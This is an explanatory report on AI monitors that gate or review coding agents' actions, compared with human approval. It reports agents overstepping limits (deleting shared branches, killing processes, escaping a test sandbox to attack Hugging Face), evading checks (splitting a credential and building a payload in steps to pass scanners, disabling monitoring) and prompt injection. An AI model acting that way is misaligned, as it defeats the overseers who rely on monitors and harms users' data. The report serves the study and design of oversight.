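# Whether people still need security dashboards when AI systems monitor other AI systems

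## What are security dashboards and human review for?

A security dashboard is a screen that shows people what is happening in an organisation's computer systems, including which alarms have gone off, how serious they look, and what each account or machine has been doing. People can usually also use it to investigate an alarm, approve a request or shut something down. Companies built dashboards to watch human users, human intruders and ordinary software. Dashboards now also have to cover AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or calling other software. AI also now does much of the monitoring. Whether people still need dashboards depends on what they use them for.

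Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases from the company's internal log of agents misbehaving. In one, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code, and copies of it can be stored on a developer's own machine or on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

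Anthropic has since put an AI monitor between the agent and its commands. An AI monitor is an AI system that judges the actions or records of another AI system and can raise an alert or block an action. Anthropic designed this one to stop a deletion like the one above, because the request was vague and the damage would be permanent. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger near miss. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran.

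In Anthropic's product, any question about a blocked action goes to the person who set the task. A bigger organisation might also send the alert to its security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch its systems for attacks and respond to them. The alert would appear on a dashboard there among many others. The developer who set the task knows what "old branches" was supposed to mean; the SOC analyst doesn't, but can see whether the same agent has also been searching for passwords, or whether agents in three other departments started deleting things that morning.

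Displaying a dashboard is a small part of what a SOC does. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, divides the work into 29 functions. Thirteen turn raw records into a picture of events by collecting logs, running detection rules, ranking alerts and displaying the result. Eleven involve deciding and acting, from planning a response to carrying out the repair, and five involve learning afterwards, such as investigating and reporting on an incident. The paper then sorts the functions by how much thought, attention and coordination each demands. Only a handful, such as extracting data or triggering a detection rule, looked light enough to automate outright. The sorting is based on expert review and earlier literature, with no timings of analysts at work, so it is only a rough guide. The paper also proposes a thirtieth function,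 supervising and configuring the AI agents themselves.

A dashboard can show only what the records behind it contain. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A SOC reads firewall logs, among other records, so cleaning them up removes evidence from its dashboard.

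### Four jobs under one name

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This definition covers several jobs but leaves one out.

In the branch example, someone or something first has to notice the delete command among the harmless commands in the same session. The next job is to judge whether the problem is real, which can't be done from the text of the command alone, because the same command would be fine if the user had asked for exactly that. The third job is to stop the command before it runs. Afterwards, somebody has to answer for the decision to the colleagues whose work vanished, or to a manager, a customer or a regulator.

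Noticing a problem takes coverage, judging it takes context, stopping an agent takes a person or program with access rights and a control that works in time, and answering for a decision takes somebody whom others can question and hold to account. In the branch case, the AI monitor would notice the problem, make a rough judgment and stop the agent before the user had looked up, but the team would get no explanation from it. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, describes a similar division of work in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. He has agents sort through his team's review pile, but he must sign off on audits himself.

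The jobs also depend on one another. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about what the agent can do, see enough of what it is doing, and have enough control over it. Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, so the findings apply to a SOC by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since an analyst who can stop an agent but cannot read its record has little way to tell when to stop it. Passi and Singh also borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the harm. Anyone who keeps the job of answering but loses the other three is in that position.

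### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while an AI system acts. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, systems run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed, in the wording of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody watching or ready to step in.

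Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in all three ways. In manual mode, the usual default until August 2026, the agent asks before it runs a command or changes a file, so the developer is in the loop. In auto mode, the AI monitor makes those decisions and the developer is on the loop, able to watch and interrupt, and notified after the monitor blocks a certain number of actions. The software can also run without a screen, as part of another automated process. Nobody is there to ask, so it shuts the agent down after the same number of blocks. The phrases therefore describe a setting more than a product, and one organisation may use all three.

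Official and academic usage is looser than these definitions. For Mitchell and colleagues, "human in the loop" includes giving feedback and labelling data as well as making decisions, because the phrase comes from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where it had different meanings. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor" what agents do. Under the strict definitions, someone who approves actions is in the loop, while someone who only monitors them is on the loop. A company could claim to follow the advice with either arrangement, though the two require very different amounts of human work.

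### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Any check on an agent, human or automated, has a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it flags. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the monitor let through 17%, or about nine. It also blocked 0.4%, or 40, of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff.

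The two rates have different denominators, so neither of them gives the share of alerts that are real. For that one has to know how common danger is. Suppose that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous (an invented figure) and that every flag reaches a dashboard. Anthropic's rates would then produce roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
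| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

The person at the screen sees 48 alerts, 40 of them false, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 1 in 250 harmless actions. The screen doesn't show the two harmful actions the monitor missed. Someone might find them later by going through the full record or by discovering the damage.

A stricter monitor misses fewer dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. The first, quicker stage of Anthropic's check missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In the example above, that would mean about 850 false alarms instead of 40.

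The 17% figure warrants some caution. Anthropic measured its own product, and with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The sample therefore excluded overreaches that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to catch.

### Two situations called "AI versus AI"

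A defender's AI may have to detect an attacker's AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that malicious actors increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and deploy them at scale. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, faced such an attack in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous agents ran the whole intrusion, and a language model that sorts the company's security data helped detect it. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a human responder within minutes.

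In the other situation, an organisation uses an AI monitor to watch its own agents, as in the branch case. The research firm Gartner promotes this idea under the name "guardian agents".

An organisation that runs its own AI agents can limit what they access, keep a full record of their actions, check each command before it runs and switch the agents off. It cannot restrict an attacker's agent or make it wait for approval, and it sees only the traces that agent leaves on its systems. Approval prompts are therefore useful only for the organisation's own agents, while a SOC dashboard is useful in both cases.

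The boundary is blurred, however, because attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads (prompt injection) and so turn an organisation's own agent against it. The Hugging Face attack also crossed the boundary, since Hugging Face was defending itself against another company's AI while OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that the intruding agents were OpenAI models under test, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped their testing environment while looking for the solution to a benchmark. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity for that test.

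### Who should do the reviewing?

Three answers are in circulation.

Anthropic and Emre Kazim both hold that people should leave routine review to AI. Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells AI governance tools, says in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that people should set the rules and take responsibility for the consequences.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say people must keep approving consequential actions. Their joint guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, gives the examples of "system resets, network egress [data leaving the network] or deletion of critical records."

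Mitchell and colleagues and Passi and Singh all argue that human review is weak as organisations now practise it, and that developers and employers have to redesign it. They partly blame approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions that are nearly all harmless. The two papers are not quite independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote both.

The first two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic has made automated approval the default on most of its plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Garcia, who is building agents to review other agents' work, wants a person involved wherever an action can't be undone.

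## How does one AI system monitor another?

An AI monitor can check an agent's action before it runs (an action gate) or read the record afterwards (after-the-fact review). A gate can prevent damage, but the agent has to wait for each verdict, so the check has to be quick. After-the-fact review can take longer and consider a whole session at once, but it finds a bad deletion only after the files are gone.

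In both designs, the monitor is usually a general-purpose language model instructed to judge an agent's work. The first monitor in Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could run on the same model. Sonnet 4.6 could therefore serve as both agent and monitor, with different instructions and a different view of the work in each role.

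### An action gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Most of what an agent does in auto mode never reaches the monitor. Anthropic keeps a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading a file or searching for a phrase, and the software allows these immediately. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The monitor reviews the rest, including most typed commands, requests to websites, changes outside the project folder and the creation of subagents (additional agents that do part of the job).

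Users can add their own rules for what to allow, but a careless rule lets the agent bypass the check. For example, if a rule allows every command beginning with "python", the agent can run any program unchecked. Auto mode suspends broad rules of this kind and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

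An action that reaches the monitor goes through one or two stages. In the first, the model answers with one word, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material with instructions to reason carefully before deciding, and its second answer replaces the first. Reasoning is slow and takes more compute, so the model does it only for the small share of actions that look suspicious.

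The monitor works from a written policy. The March version had more than twenty rules on what to block, covering the destruction or leaking of data, changes that weaken security, trust in unknown outside sources, and actions that skip a review or disturb other people's work. The monitor checks an action against those rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. It has to assess an action by its effects, whatever form the action takes, so if an agent writes a script that will assemble and run a delete command, the monitor has to assess the delete command.

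The last check matters a great deal because a command can be dangerous and still be exactly what the user wanted. Anthropic's policy is conservative here and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one case from the company's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode would block that deletion because the user never named the job.

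### Why the monitor does not read the agent's explanations

Before the monitor receives the record, the software removes all the agent's prose and all the output from its commands. This leaves mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands.

The monitor doesn't see the agent's prose because the prose could persuade it. For example, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion, and the monitor might believe it. The monitor also doesn't see the results of commands, because they can contain prompt injection. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the monitor doesn't read the page, but it does see the command that sends the passwords, which the user didn't request.

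Anthropic also tested other versions of the monitor. One that was also given the agent's prose and the command results caught fewer overreaches. Another, given neither of these nor the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The restriction deprives the monitor of useful context. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context. According to its current documentation, the software now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the monitor. Anthropic announced in August that the software also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. Because the agent does not word these facts, this seems a sensible way to give the monitor more information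 without letting the agent try to persuade it.

The agent has to read web pages and files, so a separate scanner checks them first. When the scanner finds something that looks like an injected instruction, it adds a warning to the text and lets the agent continue. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scanner, get the agent to follow the injected instruction, and produce a command that the monitor misclassifies as one the user wanted.

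Subagents need extra checks. The main agent's instructions look like user messages to a subagent, so a monitor that saw only the subagent's session would treat every task as authorised. The monitor therefore checks each task when the main agent delegates it. It reviews the subagent's work again at the end, in case something the subagent read has compromised it. If the monitor finds a problem in this final review, it adds a warning to the results but does not withhold them.

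### What happens after a block

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually wastes one attempt, and the user doesn't need to be told. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses until the user approves an action.

Users can also open a list of recent blocks and approve one. According to Anthropic's documentation, an approval must be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because a force-push overwrites the shared history of a piece of code and the user has not said which branch it may overwrite. A prohibition can be less specific. If a user writes "don't push", the monitor treats that as grounds to block a push, even where its normal rules would allow it. But the monitor finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation, and the prohibition can be lost when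 the software condenses a long session to save space. A user who needs certainty has to put the rule in the settings.

Anthropic wrote in March that the software ended a run at that limit if no person was present. The current documentation describes a weaker response, in which the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can now be refused twenty times and continue, and people will learn about the refusals only if somebody checks the record or has set up an alert. Repeated refusals are therefore an obvious thing to show on a dashboard.

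The software normally bypasses the monitor when an agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's entire home folder. Instead, the terminal shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the software refuses the command if nobody answers. This is a small example of stop by default, a rule that halts activity unless a person approves it within a set time. The software also refuses an action if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict.

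The gate slows the agent and uses computing power, because each check sends part of the record to a model and the agent waits for the reply. Anthropic called the effect small at launch but gave no measurements. Since August it has not charged most subscribers for the checks, though business accounts may still pay for some.

### The March error rates

Anthropic tested each stage on three sets of actions:

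| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overreaches | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged. It can therefore reduce false alarms but not misses, and it adds a miss whenever it clears an action that should have been blocked. Anthropic accepted almost three times as many misses to cut false alarms to about a twentieth. That may be a good trade for a developer who would otherwise have turned all checks off, but someone guarding a production database might well prefer the first stage alone.

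The middle row is based on very few actions. The 17% represents only nine, so the range around it is wide. The 6.6% works out to 3.4 actions, an impossible count that Anthropic does not explain, though it may be an average over several runs. The difference between the stages is therefore only five or six actions. The bottom row is more precise, with a range of about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those leaks itself, and real ones may look different.

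In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), and the monitor treated that as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The user could have settled the question in a few seconds if asked. In cases like this, a person has information that the monitor lacks, but asking helps only if the person reads the question.

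These rates also describe an old version of the monitor. It now normally runs on Sonnet 5, and its policy now also forbids, for example, an agent from approving its own pull request or starting another agent with its checks turned off. Anthropic's August announcement describes a study with 1,053 paid testers in which the monitor blocked 89% of planted commands. The announcement does not report a repeat of the March test on real overreaches.

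The announcement also cites Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing people down, but the evidence is weak because false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one mistaken block.

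### Codex: a gate at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands but cannot freely reach the internet. It needs approval to do anything outside those limits. In auto-review mode, a second agent decides whether to give that approval in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found another way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

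Most of the reduction in review work comes from the sandbox, an ordinary technical limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It removes the need for an AI to assess 93% of the actions. This also limits auto-review, because the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review offers no protection against an agent that strategically hides its aims, which could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage within the sandbox.

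On invented test cases, the Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaches and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers three types of attack, and falls to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues include others, such as destructive deletions. They say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to deny. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its miss rate of about 10% on overreaches doesn't show that Codex is safer than Anthropic's system, which missed 17%, because OpenAI's cases were invented and Anthropic's were real.

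The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because every user approval is counted as correct, so a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's monitor does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, the reviewer's inputs include the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. The reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing, so it could check whether job "abc123" was on the list. Reading more also exposes it to text that the agent, or an attacker, may have written to influence it.

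After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, the software interrupts the agent. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one more attempt at that exact action. The reviewer checks that attempt too, and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of block. In Claude Code, too, the user's approval cannot clear every block, and for some actions the user has to leave auto mode first. In both companies' tools, the organisation's or the vendor's policy can override the user's decision.

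OpenAI now requires auto-review for all internal use of Codex. In October it added instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring, after two of its agents had done so, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

The settings for auto-review contain the word "guardian", as does Gartner's term "guardian agents". The word is vague as a product name because it could describe a gate that blocks a command or a service that reads yesterday's records and sends a report. Vendors such as Kazim's Holistic AI have an obvious interest in the claim that AI should oversee AI. A buyer can reasonably ask them what the monitor reads, whether it can stop an action, and how often it was wrong on which test cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least partly published this information.

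### After-the-fact review: OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads whole sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, gave anything suspicious a category and a severity level, and passed it to staff. Employees read only the flagged sessions, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they saw.

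Unlike either gate, this monitor also reads the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. The three systems compare as follows:

| Material | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's commands | Yes, except simple lookups | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Results of commands | No | Relevant ones | Yes |
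| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's chain of thought | No | No | Yes |

One case shows why the full record helps. An agent met the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. A gate that checked each step separately might have allowed them all. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The review came too late to prevent that attempt, but it improved later sessions, which is the main benefit of this design.

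Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of records. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which is fewer than one per 10,000 records, or about seven a day for the safety and security teams. Many of these came from employees who were provoking the agents as a test, so ordinary work produced fewer. In real conversations, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

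People can manage seven alerts a day, but it is harder to say whether those were the right seven. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others that people might have missed. This is decent evidence that the monitor notices more than employees do in passing. It is weak evidence about the miss rate, because employees report the problems they happen to see, and those may be the easy ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure misses on real traffic with confidence.

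In March, the monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but that figure doesn't include other kinds of work. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents under test, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, not on research work of that kind.

### Closing the gap between the two designs

OpenAI has since moved its reviews closer to the time an agent acts. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an agent that can work on its own for very long periods. The agent had earlier got past a scanner that blocked a command containing a login credential. It split the credential in two, disguised both halves and reassembled them when the program ran. The new monitor follows the entire session as it happens. It can pause the agent and alert the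 user, who decides whether the work should continue.

OpenAI tested it by replaying a few situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one case they missed, the agent issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. The rating seems to reflect what happened more than what the agent tried to do, and a security team might have rated it differently.

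By late October OpenAI had built its monitoring in layers, each needing more computation than the one before. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the first layer as a set of activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal calculations. The probes need little computation but raise many false alarms. A language model then reviews the flagged activity, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. The investigating agent can read the monitored agent's earlier work and run code to test the evidence. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the same system, sensitive work goes through another automated step that compares the monitored agent's record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

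Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the language model. The model now reviews it at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes responding to a message, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. In March, the 30-minute period began only after the session ended, so an agent could work all day without review.

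As a safeguard, OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Without such a sample, a company learns what a monitor missed only when someone happens to find the damage. But the next layer is also an AI, and the sample won't reveal anything that both overlook.

OpenAI extended similar monitoring to all outside customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and described the computing power required as "significant". It also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so reading it may reveal less.

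People now step in at the end of a long automated process, but that can still be early enough to make a difference. In September, an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

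## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

The person who reviewed OpenAI's alert in September had one suspicious event to investigate. A developer who runs a coding agent in manual mode instead has to answer a permission prompt before each command. According to Anthropic, developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and most of the commands are probably safe. In August 2026, the company published an experiment on how often people notice an unsafe one.

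### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

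The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the monitor allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

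| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the monitor allowed it, they would stop 943 commands, compared with 937 for the monitor alone. Adding a person to every session would therefore raise the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

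The gain is small partly because the monitor missed only 116 commands, and partly because the testers were especially likely to miss those too. They refused 15% of the commands the monitor caught, but only 5% of the ones it missed. If the testers' errors had not been correlated with the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 instead of six.

A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every command were a separate test. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If two or three wordings account for most of the monitor's misses, the difference may come mostly from those wordings.

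The figure of 943 also assumes that either the person or the monitor can veto a command, whereas auto mode lets users overrule some blocks. If the testers had been free to overrule the monitor, and had approved commands as readily as they did in the experiment, only 137 of its 937 blocks would have stood. Letting users overrule a good monitor can therefore make it less effective, though 137 is a worst case, because people would presumably look harder at a command if they were told the monitor had blocked it.

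### Is it only fatigue?

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The decline is probably due to approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even when they had seen few prompts. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but on these figures it would leave most of the gap between testers and the monitor.

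Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the decline may have another explanation, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far does the result carry?

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) repeats the figures without an independent check. Simon Willison (2026), on his weblog, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out the monitor still let 11% of the commands through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

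The testers were working on unfamiliar code in an artificial environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people also often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the study can't separate these opposing effects. Still, to match the monitor, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which is a lot to expect from higher stakes alone.

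A more serious limit is that Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, which a reader can recognise without knowing much about the task. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March instead involved judging what the user had agreed to. The developer who set a task knows that, but a tester working through a vendor's exercise knows much less about it. The experiment therefore compared people and the monitor on work the monitor does well, and gave people little chance to use their main advantage.

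The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the monitor. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate in March showed that it doesn't do this, but a full comparison would count the harmless commands that the testers and the monitor refused in the same sessions.

### An outside test with everyday tasks

No outside group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The closest independent test is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

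One group of 34 people, who had to approve or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the overreaches and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. That is far better than 13.6%, and the design may partly explain why. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them concerned an overreach, so participants who paid attention soon had a reason to keep doing so.

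The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, though. The overreaches in Yan's study were mostly mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Approving the phone call was hardly a failure of oversight, but 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to excuse.

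For a second group, of 44 people, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaches (142 of 308). An organisation that measured only its monitor's miss rate would have recorded zero misses and overlooked these approvals.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaches the assistant asked them about. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. Even so, people who say they want to be asked may not examine the request when it comes.

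### What the approval rates mean

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous actions. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. Users who refuse 3% would then be refusing too many, and some of those refusals may have nothing to do with safety. The rate is informative only if someone knows which commands should have been refused, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

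Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work (39%), which suggests that they read the plans and judge them. There is only one plan to read, it is in ordinary language, and it is about what the developer wants to build. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous steps in the plans, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice such steps.

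A sound plan can also lead to a dangerous command. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan to upload the report would have looked fine. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the software prompted the user to choose what to do next.

Many users no longer see most approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of them had a rule broad enough to allow nearly any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without an AI monitor, the commands Claude Code runs for these developers would often go unreviewed.

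*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the user had seen a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to problems, because people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

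### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval and auto mode. In May and June 2026 it collected sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, taking only those its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

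In 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, the model found harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested. This supports the experiment's result, but it is much weaker evidence because the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode.

Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. Users who follow Anthropic's advice on high-stakes production changes put some of the most dangerous work in the manual group. Other differences could favour manual mode. For example, agents in auto mode can run for longer, which gives them more opportunities to do damage in a single session.

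Both percentages also describe flagged sessions only, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode, so they can't settle which mode causes less harm overall. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (both invented figures), flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Nothing suggests that the real figures have this pattern.

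### Why people approve what they should refuse

Researchers who study human attention examined versions of this problem long before coding agents existed. They distinguish complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it usually works, from automation bias, in which people accept what the system proposes or assume nothing is wrong because it has raised no alarm.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's data, describes two experiments. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within the first half hour. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues gave some participants in a flight simulation an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them of a problem. Participants with the aid missed 41% of those problems, compared with 3% for participants without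 it. These accounts are second-hand and the tasks were very different, so the percentages can't be applied to coding agents.

The 1999 result is still relevant to having a person back up an AI monitor. The estimate of 943 catches assumes that people would be as alert with a monitor in place as the testers were when approving commands themselves. If people relax because the monitor has raised no alarm, they may not make even the six extra catches.

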